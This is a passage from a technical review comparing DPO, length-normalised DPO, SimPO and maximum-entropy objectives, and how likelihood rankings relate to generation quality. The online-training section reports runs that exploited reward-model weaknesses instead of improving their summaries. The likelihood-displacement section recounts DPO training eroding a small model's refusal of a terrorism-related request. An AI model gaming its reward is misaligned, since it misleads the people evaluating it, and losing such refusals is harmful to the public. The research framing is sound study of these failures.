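| Normalised DPO | 5 × 10^−7 | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| Normalised DPO | 5 × 10^−7 | 10 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Normalised DPO | 5 × 10^−7 | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
| Normalised DPO | 1 × 10^−7 | 5 | 3 | 56.1 |
| Normalised DPO | 5 × 10^−7 | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

The developers concluded that only normalised DPO improved on the starting checkpoint, and they adopted it. The table is weaker evidence for that choice than its later use suggests. Normalised DPO had six runs, SimPO two and DPO one. With the same learning rate and number of passes as the DPO run, normalised DPO scored between 46.8 and 55.7, depending on β. The best run made a single pass over the data and scored 3.9 points higher than the run with the same β and three passes, but ordinary DPO was not tried with a single pass.

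The two SimPO runs may also understate how well SimPO performs. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), SimPO averaged 62.4 on eleven benchmarks after a search over 32 settings. DPO averaged 63.4 with the same preference pairs and starting model.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) provide a more controlled measurement in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. They combine the average log-ratio with a margin that grows with how strongly the annotators preferred y_w, and with a learned scale for each prompt that makes the loss more or less sensitive. They set β to about 18 by multiplying 0.05, their value for ordinary DPO, by the median answer length of 364.5 tokens.

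Their full method beat DPO on 65.3% of 800 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, according to a reward model, and SimPO beat the same DPO model on 58.9%. Most of the full method's lead over DPO comes from the learned scale, because the win rate drops to 56.6% when the scale is held constant. A version with the same margins but neither the learned scale nor normalisation reached 54.8%, so dividing by length added about 1.8 points. On a separate set of 400 prompts, it added 3.9 points. Normalisation probably has a small positive effect here, but the confidence intervals are several points wide on each side, and each model comes from a single training run.

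### Use in released models

Length-normalised DPO has become common in openly documented models, mostly with the β of 5 from *Tulu 3*. The 7 and 32 billion parameter models in *Olmo 3* (2025) use it. Their developers searched over the learning rate and the amount of data but kept the other settings fixed, so they didn't test β = 5 again.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses the same value for most of the models in a comparison of preference datasets. It also describes DPO as inherently length-normalised, but the original loss is not. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) cites the Tülu work as showing better results and less length bias, but the table above contains only benchmark averages.

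Some developers choose the length-normalised loss because of a feature of their data. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports normalising because a model could otherwise have fit 447 preference pairs about writing style using length alone.

The case for averaging is stronger for models that write long chains of reasoning. Over 30,000 tokens, a shift of 0.001 nats per token changes the summed log-ratio by 30, which at β = 0.1 is a reward of 3. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) describe a model of this kind with one billion parameters, built for mathematics. After distillation from a larger model and before reinforcement learning, they ran 140 updates of normalised DPO with β = 5, averaging to keep differences in length out of the reward.

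Limite's answers nevertheless became much longer during this stage. The mean length rose from 27,725 to 35,506 tokens on problems from the 2025 AIME, and from 40,908 to 65,128 on research-level problems. Accuracy fell on four of seven benchmarks with a limit of about 61,000 tokens per answer, but rose on all seven, by 4 to 9 points, with twice that limit, so the longer reasoning was useful when the model had enough tokens to finish. Prignano and colleagues report no run with summed log-ratios, so it is unclear whether the answers would have grown even more without normalisation.

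## Whether the preferred answer should be the more likely one

So far, a pair has counted as an error if y_l remains the more likely answer. Chen and colleagues justify this on the grounds that users get text sampled from the trained model, not from its ratio to the reference. They therefore consider the likelihood ranking more important in practice than the ranking by DPO's reward. Their argument depends on the assumption that a well-trained model's likelihood ranking matches people's ranking of answers by quality. DPO's theory doesn't make that assumption, and for many pairs it implies the opposite ranking.

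### The reference model as a prior

At the optimum of the penalised RLHF objective, each answer's probability is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read this formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r(x, y)/β) as the evidence, and the trained model as the posterior.

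On this reading, DPO's log-ratio reward measures how much the evidence has raised or lowered an answer's likelihood relative to the prior. The final likelihood also depends on the prior, so it can rank two answers differently from the reward.

Suppose a user asks when a shop closes, and raters like "It closes at six" and "The shop shuts its doors at six" equally. The reference model writes the first a thousand times as often because the wording is more common. After perfect training, the two log-ratio rewards are equal, as they should be, so both probabilities have been multiplied by the same factor and the first answer is still a thousand times as likely. The difference in likelihood reflects how people usually phrase things, and nobody would gain from a model that used both wordings equally often.

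The prior also keeps the model from collapsing onto the highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues argue that such a collapse would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, partly because a full distribution over answers can represent the model's uncertainty.

### The optimal log-ratio for a pair

Theorem 3.1 of Chen and colleagues states exactly how far perfect training should move a pair. Let α be the share of raters who prefer y_w to y_l. Dividing the optimal probability of y_w by that of y_l cancels Z(x) and leaves

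π*(y_w|x) / π*(y_l|x) = (π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) · exp((r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/β).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, α = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), so the difference in rewards is log(α/(1 − α)). Substituting this and taking logarithms gives

log π*(y_w|x) − log π*(y_l|x) = log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x) + (1/β) · log(α/(1 − α)).

Perfect training therefore adds a fixed number of nats to the lead of y_w, whatever lead or deficit it had under the reference model. The size of this shift depends only on α and β:

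| Share preferring y_w | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 41 | 4.1 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| 75% | 110 | 11 | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 220 | 22 | 2.2 | 0.22 |
| 99.9% | 691 | 69 | 6.9 | 0.69 |

In the worked pair from the section on the two rankings, the reference gap is 78 nats and β is 0.1. If 90% of raters prefer y_w, perfect training still leaves its log-probability 56 nats below that of y_l. y_w becomes the more likely response only when α, the share of raters who prefer it, exceeds σ(7.8), which means that fewer than one rater in about 2,400 disagrees.

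In that example, DPO stopped with a reward margin of 1.8 and the log-likelihood of y_w still 60 nats below that of y_l. The formula gives this result for α = 0.86. If 86% of raters prefer y_w, the model is already optimal on this pair, and making y_w more likely than y_l would greatly overstate how much people prefer it.

Most datasets contain one label per pair, which isn't enough to determine that α is 0.86. With a single label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. Chen and colleagues warn against treating one rater's choice as α = 1, which would make the optimal ratio infinite. The margin a real run reaches on a given pair depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and what the model learns from similar pairs. So the theorem shows that leaving y_l more likely can be correct, but it doesn't show that DPO does this for the right pairs.

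The prior can also give the answer with worse content a higher probability. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the rarer of two answers, and the other is a thousand times as likely under the reference model. At β = 0.1, perfect training multiplies the odds of the rarer answer against the common one by about 58, so the common answer remains about 17 times as likely. This is harmless if the answers differ only in wording, but it is a bad result if the common answer repeats a popular misconception that the rarer one corrects.

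A preferred kind of answer has a better chance of becoming the more likely one than a preferred single string does. If every wording of the correction earns one reward and every wording of the misconception earns another, the ratio of their total probabilities shifts by the same factor of 58. A reference model that gives the correction 10% of the time and the misconception 90% of the time would, after perfect training, give the correction about 86% of the time. A particular wording of the correction could still be less likely than a particular wording of the misconception.

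### Idealised ranking accuracies

Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that DPO's theory can't account for the low likelihood ranking accuracies they measured. They apply the formula to each pair in AlpacaFarm's validation data, where four people judged every pair, and calculate the idealised ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs where a perfectly trained model would give y_w the higher likelihood. Since they don't know β for every model, they calculate this accuracy for β = 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 10 and report the lowest, median and highest results.

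The median is 99% for Zephyr, Tulu 2 and Llama 2 and 93% for Gemma when measured by summed log-likelihood. It is 97% or 98% for the first three and 73% for Gemma when measured by average log-likelihood. The trained models scored between 40% and 54%, which looks like a very large shortfall.

The idealised accuracy depends heavily on β. Because y_w always has the majority of the votes, a smaller β can only move pairs into the right order, so the highest figure is for β = 0.01 and the median is for β = 1. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) report in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* that Zephyr and Tulu 2 both used β = 0.1.

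Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of β by training the supervised version of Zephyr with DPO and measuring summed likelihood ranking accuracy on UltraFeedback's validation pairs. This accuracy was 43.5% before training, 49.5% with β = 0.1, 60.5% with β = 0.01 and 70.4% with β = 0.005. Reward accuracy changed much less over the same range of β, from 71.8% to 76.6%.

Unanimous votes are a second source of uncertainty. They make α = 1, for which the formula gives an infinite shift, so Chen and colleagues replace the missing minority share with 0.001. At β = 0.1, a vote of four to none then shifts a pair by 69 nats, compared with 11 for three to one. But if the true share preferring y_w is 90%, four people will still all prefer it about two times in three, and a 90% share gives a shift of only 22 nats. A pair with a reference gap of 40 nats would count as correctable if the minority share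 is 0.1%, but not if it is 10%.

The summed figures are also hard to reconcile with the formula. At β = 1, the largest possible shift is 6.9 nats. The reference models ranked more than half of the pairs in the wrong order by summed log-likelihood, so a median of 99% would require nearly all of those pairs to have gaps smaller than 6.9 nats. Differences in length alone usually produce larger gaps. At β = 10, no pair can shift by more than 0.7 nats, yet the lowest figure for three of the four models is still 90% or 91%. The published description of the calculation doesn't explain this.

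The averaged figures are more plausible numerically, but they apply to a different training method. They add the whole shift to the difference in *average* log-likelihood, which gives the optimum of length-normalised DPO. Zephyr and Tulu 2 were trained with ordinary DPO, whose optimum spreads the shift over all the tokens of an answer. The models may well fall short of their optimum, but these figures don't reliably measure by how much.

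### The optimum without a reference model

There is a version of the theory in which the preferred answer should always be the more likely one. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, so that the model maximises the average of

r(x, y) − τ log π(y|x)

over its own answers. The constant τ is a temperature that controls the size of the bonus. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün follow DPO's derivation with this objective. (They write the temperature as α, which here already stands for the share of raters.) The same steps as before give the optimum

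π*(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x).

No reference model appears, and the exponential always increases with the reward, so the order by summed likelihood is the order by reward. Solving for the reward and cancelling Z(x) within a pair, again as in DPO, leaves the loss

−log σ(τ log π_θ(y_w|x) − τ log π_θ(y_l|x)).

Liu and colleagues had already proved this equivalence in 2024, and Çağatan and Akgün build on their result to reach SimPO.

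The formula still contains a prior, which is uniform. If there are k possible answers, the KL divergence from the uniform distribution is log k minus the entropy, so rewarding entropy is the same as penalising distance from a model that gives every string the same probability. Under that prior, the two wordings about the shop's closing time would have to become equally probable.

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) defend this optimum as the right aim for questions of opinion. They want a model's answers to match the distribution of people's preferences. If 60% of people prefer that the model recommend coffee and 40% prefer that it recommend tea, it should recommend coffee 60% of the time. The formula above gives this result when τ = 1.

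*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* objects that KL-penalised training passes on the biases of a reference model that has not yet been aligned. The training can also exaggerate a majority preference. If 60% of people prefer one of two responses and the reference model gives both equal probability, the optimal model at β = 0.1 chooses the preferred one 98% of the time. In the extreme case, which the paper calls preference collapse, minority preferences all but vanish. The paper doesn't ask for a model's probabilities to match people's preferences on questions with a single correct answer.

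Their first experiments with the method produced text that people would not write. For the language model OPT-1.3B, perplexity was 2,344 with the entropy bonus and about 7 with the KL penalty. The difference was much smaller for Llama 2 7B, which had a perplexity of 7.15 with the bonus and 5.48 with the penalty.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that the cause is the number of meaningless strings, which would also make sampling by average log-likelihood produce mostly gibberish. OPT's vocabulary allows about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens. If a good answer's reward exceeds that of gibberish by 10, then at τ = 1 the answer is 22,000 times as likely as any one meaningless string. That is far too little to outweigh them all, so the exact optimum would almost never write a readable sentence, even though it would rank every pair correctly.

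The fix applies the entropy bonus only to responses that resemble natural language and heavily penalises all others. This restores part of what the reference model supplied. Compared with standard RLHF, the change reduced the divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama 2 7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

Liu and colleagues tested the reference-free loss on fixed preference pairs, using the supervised version of Zephyr and the best β they found for each method. The model trained with this loss gave the preferred answer a higher summed log-likelihood in 69.7% of validation pairs, compared with 60.5% for DPO. However, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.8%, below DPO's 16.3%, and its answers were about twice as long. They also tried a reference that scores each answer without the prompt, which corrects for how common the wording is in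 general. With that reference, the win rate was 13.6% and the answers were only slightly longer than DPO's.

### Length normalisation and the margin as additions

The maximum-entropy derivation ends with summed log-likelihoods, so it gives CPO's preference term rather than SimPO's loss. Çağatan and Akgün state that length normalisation and the target margin don't follow from the derivation and are practical modifications added afterwards.

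They describe dividing by length as scaling the temperature τ with the length of the answer. But the derivation uses one temperature for all answers to a prompt. If τ differs between the two answers in a pair, the formula for the optimum no longer applies, and the answer with the higher reward is no longer guaranteed to be the more likely one.

Length-normalised DPO also yields SimPO's reward if the reference model picks each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of V tokens. Every answer then has an average reference log-likelihood of −log V, so the reference terms cancel even when the answers differ in length, leaving SimPO's loss with γ = 0. Gorbatovski and colleagues remark in a footnote that SimPO can be treated as having a uniform reference, and the equivalence is exact with averaged log-ratios and this token-by-token reference. The underlying objective is then the one that Grinsztajn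 and colleagues derived, in which the reward's effect on an answer's probability grows with the answer's length.

The margin exaggerates preferences without reversing them. If the labels for a pair came in their true proportions, 60% for one answer and 40% for the other, the loss without a margin would be lowest at a reward difference of 0.41, the Bradley-Terry value. With a margin of γ = 1, the minimum would move to 0.73. A 50% split would still give a difference of zero.

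### Online training with an entropy bonus

Çağatan and Akgün also tested whether the maximum-entropy objective works online, with the model generating new text throughout training. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. They used RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each sampled summary's reward with those of other samples for the same prompt. In one set of runs they subtracted the usual KL penalty from the reward model's score, and in the other they added an entropy bonus, divided by length so that the model couldn't increase the bonus just by writing more. They then used GPT-4o-mini to compare the results with the dataset's reference summaries.

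At a learning rate of 10^−6, the KL-penalised runs were stable. At the same rate, the entropy runs soon overoptimised, meaning that they exploited weaknesses in the reward model instead of writing better summaries. Lower rates helped, but not consistently:

| Model | Entropy runs at lower learning rates |
|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Stable at 10^−7 and better than the supervised model |
| Pythia 2.8B | Overoptimised at 10^−7 and 5 × 10^−8 with all six bonus sizes, and never beat the supervised model |
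| Pythia 6.9B | Stable at 10^−7 |

Even for the 1B model, runs with no entropy bonus did about as well, so the bonus wasn't what kept training stable. In the unstable runs, entropy rose as the summaries got worse. Çağatan and Akgün's explanation is that the KL penalty grows as the model drifts from the reference and pulls it back, while the entropy bonus rewards the model more for text to which it assigns low probability, so nothing pulls it back.

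Limiting each update to a very small range did not prevent the 2.8B model from collapsing. Penalising entropy instead of rewarding it stabilised the 1B model at 10^−6 and gave a win rate competitive with that of the KL penalty, but no setting worked for the 2.8B model.

Each configuration was run with only one random seed, so it's unclear whether the middle-sized model did worst because of its size. The 2.8B model's collapse is harder to attribute to chance, because it happened with every bonus size. The comparison also changes two things at once, since the entropy bonus was normalised by length and the KL penalty was not.

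### Why SimPO can still work on fixed pairs

If a uniform prior offers so little protection, SimPO's good benchmark results need another explanation. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that fixed training data and the target margin do part of what the reference model does in DPO. SimPO doesn't train on text the model generates during training, so it can't search for strings that a reward model scores too highly. They also argue that DPO's reference term usually sets only a small margin for each pair, so a constant γ can roughly replace it. In a DPO run with Pythia 1B, the reference model's log-ratio between the two answers stayed within a fairly narrow range.

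That measurement is an average over each training batch, so it can hide large differences between pairs. Chen and colleagues found pairs in Anthropic's dialogue data with reference gaps above 400, and a constant margin is a poor substitute for a term that large. The argument also depends on both answers having come from the reference model, which isn't true of the UltraFeedback pairs that Meng and colleagues used for Mistral-Base.

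The starting point probably matters at least as much, because a low learning rate keeps SimPO close to the fluent model it starts from. Çağatan and Akgün's own SimPO runs with Pythia 1B fit this explanation. At a learning rate of 10^−6, which works for DPO, every run overoptimised, even with no margin (γ = 0), and larger margins made the overoptimisation worse. At 2 × 10^−7, SimPO trained well. Its success seems to depend on stopping far short of the optimum that the maximum-entropy derivation describes.

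## Whether better likelihood rankings bring better text

Meng and colleagues write that SimPO ranks held-out preference pairs more accurately by likelihood, and that this produces a better model. That accuracy is measured on supplied answers rather than on the text the model generates for users. Chen and colleagues point out that a model could learn to classify supplied answers very well and still write badly. The claim that better ranking produces a better model therefore needs its own evidence.

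### Ranking accuracy and win rate near the reference model

Chen and colleagues tracked both measures in Pythia 2.8B, on the dialogue data where they had found that DPO rarely flips a ranking. To measure the win rate, they had the model answer 500 prompts from the training data and used AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge to assess the answers.

They first followed the checkpoints of one DPO run through a single pass over the data, and plotted ranking accuracy and win rate against the distance the model's weights had moved. Both rose early in the run, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. The loss on held-out pairs was still improving then, so a developer watching it for overfitting would have seen no warning.

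They then trained a set of models with a modified loss that multiplies the reference gap c by a constant w, here called the reference weight:

−log σ(β · [log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x) + w · c]).

(The paper writes the constant as γ, but it is unrelated to SimPO's target margin.) Setting w = 1 gives DPO, and w = 0 removes the reference model. On the worked pair, the loss at which the preferred answer becomes more likely than the other rises from 0.0004 at w = 1 to 0.02 at w = 0.5 and 0.69 at w = 0. At w = 2, the loss on this pair is already 0.0004 before training begins, so training on it would barely change the model.

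Chen and colleagues trained models at nine reference weights from 0 to 2 and took the best model for each. The two measures again rose together among models that stayed near their starting parameters and diverged among those that had moved further. They were also more closely related at high reference weights.

Chen and colleagues speculate that a model learns to write mostly during pretraining, and that increasing the reward margin when the model is already far from the reference damages this ability. Their evidence comes from one model on one dataset, with prompts the model had trained on. Distance from the reference isn't always harmful. On Mistral-Base, Meng and colleagues got better win rates with a smaller β, even though it increased the KL divergence from the reference model. They suggest that staying close to a weak reference may not be worthwhile.

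*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) also found that models trained offline, on a fixed set of preference pairs, classified 60% to 70% of pairs correctly, far more than models trained online, on answers they generated during training. But the online models wrote better text. Across all the runs, better classification seemed to go with worse writing, though the two groups also learned from different text, which could produce that correlation by itself.

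### The sweep over SimPO's target margin

SimPO's reward accuracy is likelihood ranking accuracy by average log-likelihood, the measure that is supposed to guide generation, so experiments with SimPO test the claim more directly. Meng and colleagues trained models with different target margins γ and measured their reward accuracy on held-out pairs. Accuracy kept rising as γ increased, but the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose at first and then fell. Beyond some value of γ, the models ranked more pairs correctly but wrote worse answers.

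Larger values of γ also spread out the reward margins and lowered the average log-likelihood of the preferred answers. The loss permits this drop because it depends only on the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one. With SimPO's settings for Mistral-Base, the target lead is 0.8 nats per token. After DPO training, the worked pair has averages of −1.20 for y_w and −1.05 for y_l. SimPO could reach its target by raising y_w to −0.25 and leaving y_l unchanged, but the loss would be the same if y_w fell to −1.40 and y_l to −2.20.

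Meng and colleagues conclude that the reward margin alone doesn't determine the quality of the text. They suspect a trade-off between fitting the rewards and keeping the likelihoods well calibrated, and leave the question to future work.

### Likelihood over-optimisation

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-Optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss adapted from SLiC-HF, with six settings of each method's main constant. They trained on UltraFeedback and a private collection of more than 100,000 pairs. At regular intervals, they recorded the average log-likelihoods of y_w and y_l on held-out pairs and had the model answer 433 prompts. A private reward model scored each answer and a competitor's, and the logistic function of the difference between the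 two scores gave the win probability.

The checkpoints with the best win probabilities often had likelihoods for y_w and y_l in the middle of the range, so a more likely preferred answer did not reliably mean better text. Runs that opened the widest gap between the two likelihoods did not win more often, and with DPO and IPO, a very wide gap coincided with a falling win probability after about 1,000 steps.

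A quadratic curve relating the likelihood of y_w to win probability against GPT-3.5 Turbo had about 25% less error than a straight line. This is a large improvement, even though a quadratic always fits at least as well as a line. Answer length doesn't seem to explain the result, since it had no significant correlation with the likelihood of y_w for either model.

Shi and colleagues attribute the peak to diversity. Within each method, models that gave preferred answers a lower likelihood tended to produce more varied text, which helped up to a point. On two sets of trivia-style questions, however, models that gave preferred answers a higher likelihood scored better. The best likelihood therefore depends on whether the task calls for recall or open-ended writing.

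Shi and colleagues also looked for signs that the likelihood of y_w had fallen too far. With DPO and IPO, the entropy over the ten most likely next tokens first rose, as probability spread from the tokens of preferred answers to other plausible ones. It then began to fall, often at about the same time as the win probability. They interpret this reversal as the model starting to assign more probability to tokens that people would not want. With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising, but the ten most likely tokens held a shrinking share of the total probability. This left more probability for other tokens, including words from the wrong language.

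Adding a supervised loss on y_w to DPO did not remove the problem. The extra loss barely changed performance when it barely changed the likelihood of y_w. It could also raise that likelihood too much. The checkpoints compared differ in many ways, so these comparisons can't establish that a lower likelihood caused the better text.

### Where the lost probability goes

A pairwise loss constrains the difference in reward between two answers, but not what happens to everything else the model could write. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, illustrate this with a reference model that can give only three answers, A, B and C. The preference data contain one pair, in which B is preferred to A. The table adds three models that could result from training with β = 1, and their win rates against the reference model under a judge who always prefers B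 to A and A to C. A tie counts as half a win.

| | A | B | C | DPO loss | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 50.0% |
| Model 1 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 55.8% |
| Model 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 32.5% |
| Model 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 27.3% |

All three trained models rank the pair correctly by both likelihood and reward. Models 1 and 2 have the same loss because B is twice as likely as A in both, but in model 2 both answers have lost probability to C, which never appeared in the data. Model 3 generates the worst answers despite having the lowest loss.

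Researchers call this fall in the likelihood of preferred answers "likelihood displacement". *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that discuss DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both answers towards zero. The probability these answers lose can shift to harmful ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) recounts an experiment by Razin and colleagues with Gemma 2B, a small chat model from Google. Before training, the model refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency. DPO training moved probability away from refusals, and the model could then comply.

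Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace the problem to the loss and call it likelihood underdetermination. Adding the same constant to the log-likelihoods of y_w and y_l leaves DPO's loss unchanged. The two versions of the earlier worked pair differ by such a constant, 42 nats. SimPO's loss is also unchanged when the same constant is added to both average log-likelihoods, so removing the reference model doesn't solve the problem.

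The loss doesn't require both likelihoods to fall, so something else must cause the drop. Guo and colleagues suggest that training makes the model forget what initially made both answers far more likely than meaningless text, and that once the margin is wide, the gradient is too small to restore their likelihoods. Other researchers point to pairs whose two answers are very similar, or to a side effect of the softmax in which pushing y_l down concentrates probability on outputs that were already most likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) adds that two models can improve the same objective while redistributing probability in very different ways.

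Guo and colleagues show what the loss is missing by splitting it in two. For a reward margin Δ,

−log σ(Δ) = −Δ/2 + ½ · (−log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ)).

The term −Δ/2 falls without limit as Δ grows, which favours y_w over y_l. The remaining term stays the same if the two answers swap places, so it doesn't depend on the label. It is smallest at Δ = 0, so it acts as a regulariser that penalises any difference between the two log-ratio rewards. For the worked pair, with Δ = 1.8, the terms are −0.90 and 1.05, which add up to the loss of 0.15.

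The regulariser needs no labels, so it could compare every possible pair of answers. It would then reach its minimum only when the trained model equals the reference. Ordinary DPO applies it only to the two answers in each labelled pair. If the probabilities of both answers fall by the same factor, the difference between their rewards stays the same and the penalty doesn't change. If the regulariser compared all pairs, the two answers' rewards would fall relative to those of all the unlabelled answers, and the penalty would grow.

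Guo and colleagues prove that if the loss with the full regulariser has an optimum, training multiplies the probabilities of all unlabelled answers by one common factor. It multiplies an answer's probability by more than this factor if the answer is preferred on balance, and by less if it is dispreferred. With a single preference pair, the preferred answer must become more likely, because its factor is the largest and probabilities can only add up to one if the largest factor exceeds one.

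Nobody can compute the full regulariser over every possible text, so Guo and colleagues propose combining all unlabelled answers into one artificial answer, whose probability is one minus the total for the labelled ones. When the labelled answers are of ordinary length, the artificial answer has nearly all the probability before and after training, so its log-ratio stays close to zero. In practice, the extra comparisons therefore penalise large changes in the likelihoods of y_w and y_l from their values under the reference model. Guo and colleagues report results comparable to DPO's or better.

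A fall in likelihood needn't ruin the text, however. Im and colleagues found that in a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with DPO, the log-probability of most tokens had changed by less than 2.5 nats. The token with the largest drop in each answer had typically lost about 10 nats, making it roughly 22,000 times less likely. A few such tokens account for much of the fall in an answer's likelihood. Im and colleagues think this explains how DPO can improve a model's writing while making the preferred answers less likely.

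### The argument for judging models by win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue in *Preference learning made easy* that preference data alone support only one kind of evaluation, a form of win rate. They start from two conditions that a model's score should meet.

The first condition, preference-consistency, applies when there is one prompt, the model always gives one answer, and its opponent always gives another. The score must then rise with the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. The second condition, prevalence-consistency, requires the score to weight outcomes by how often they occur. If a model behaves like model P 70% of the time and like model Q 30%, its score must be 0.7 times P's score plus 0.3 times Q's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

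Together, these conditions determine the score up to the choice of an increasing function h. Any model is a mixture of models that each always give a single answer, so its score is the average of theirs, weighted by how often it gives each answer. Preference-consistency determines the score in each single-answer case. The score is therefore the average of h(p) over prompts, the model's answers and the opponent's answers, where p is the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. If h(p) = p, this is the ordinary win rate.

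Ranking accuracy violates prevalence-consistency because it gives a pair the same weight however rarely the model would write either answer. In the three-answer example, ranking accuracy is 100% for all the trained models, but their win rates range from 27.3% to 55.8%. DPO's loss also violates prevalence-consistency. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that no theorem guarantees a higher expected reward when DPO's loss falls. Zhang and Ranganath show that fresh samples from the current model would not fully fix DPO's loss, because the loss for a pair depends on the model's own estimate of the preference as well as the judge's.

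The conclusion depends on what the conditions leave out. They require using the judge's preferences uncorrected, including any preference for long answers, so AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate doesn't strictly qualify. They also require averaging, which excludes scores for diversity or for a model's worst answer. The conditions also don't specify which opponent or which h to use, and different choices can favour different models. Someone who cares about factual accuracy, for example, has reasons to use other tests that don't come from preference data.

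Training directly on win rate was also difficult. Zhang and Ranganath used reinforcement learning to optimise several versions of it with Pythia 2.8B. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the resulting models beat the starting model between 34% and 70% of the time, and no version was consistently best. Training with the same judge used for evaluation did not reliably help. How well a run had reduced its own training loss predicted its win rate better than the choice of objective did. For DPO, they recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate instead of loss.

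### Experiments that change the rankings

Correlations between checkpoints don't show whether improving a model's likelihood ranking would improve its text. Liu, Liu and Cohan tested a reference-free loss that improved on DPO's likelihood ranking but lowered the win rate. It also doubled the length of the answers, so the change in ranking may not explain the lower win rate.

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, changed reward accuracy without such a change in length. Their method takes two preference pairs, labeled by which preference is stronger, and trains the model to give the stronger pair a larger reward margin. The "iterative" version uses every pair equally often as the stronger one. The "random" version draws comparisons at random, which gives strong preferences more weight. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback with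 six random seeds and used a reward model to compare its answers with those of ordinary DPO.

| | Reward accuracy | Win rate over DPO | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2% | | 11.7% |
| Iterative version | 80.0% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| Random version | 71.1% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

The iterative version gained almost nine points of accuracy and produced better text than DPO, but the random version produced even better text with no gain in accuracy. Chittepu and colleagues found that the iterative version classified more weak preferences correctly but did worse on strong ones. They suspect that it overfitted to noisy labels. Reward accuracy gives equal weight to near ties and clear preferences, so it can rise while the model gets worse at the distinctions that matter most to a judge.

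*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) got worse results than DPO when it emphasised pairs that the model's implicit reward ranks wrongly, and better results when it emphasised correctly ranked pairs. This suggests that DPO's main failing is not the pairs it leaves in the wrong order. Both variants multiply DPO's loss by a factor based on p, the preference probability that the implicit reward assigns to the label, which is σ of the reward margin. A factor of 1 − p emphasises wrongly ranked pairs, while p^0.05 shifts the emphasis slightly towards correctly ranked ones. With the p^0.05 factor, the length-controlled win rate rose from DPO's 48.2% to 54.7% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 20.6% to 22.5% for Mistral-Base.

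The two changes differ greatly in strength. On a pair with a reward margin of 1.8, DPO's gradient weight is 0.14. The factor 1 − p cuts this to 0.04, while p^0.05 leaves it almost unchanged. A gentler emphasis on wrong pairs might have done less harm. *FocalPO* also defines right and wrong by the log-ratio reward, so the worked pair counts as right even though its likelihoods are in the wrong order. The experiment is therefore evidence against concentrating on wrong pairs in general, and weaker evidence about the likelihood ranking.

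Im and colleagues tested a penalty that keeps the sum of the two answers' geometric-mean token probabilities near its value under the reference model. In the worked pair, DPO training lowers this sum from 0.69 to 0.65. They compared the penalty with adding a supervised loss on y_w to DPO and with DPOP, a variant of DPO that discourages falls in the likelihood of y_w. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose length-controlled win rate was 18.8% before preference training.

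| | Reward accuracy, UltraFeedback | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 76.2% | 26.7% |
| SimPO with the penalty | 75.8% | 25.5% |
| DPO with the penalty | 77.2% | 25.0% |
| DPO | 74.7% | 21.7% |
| DPOP | 61.9% | 15.9% |
| DPO with a supervised loss | 37.7% | 4.1% |

Across the whole table, methods with poor reward accuracy also produce poor text, so ranking accuracy has some relevance. Among the four methods with accuracy above 74%, however, the most accurate is only third by win rate. The penalty helped DPO and slightly hurt SimPO, although the DPO version also divides by length, which may account for part of its gain. Adding a supervised loss to raise the likelihood of y_w made this model's text far worse. The drop was much smaller for Mistral 7B Instruct, from 23.7% with DPO to 20.1%, and the added loss improved its scores on knowledge and reasoning tests.

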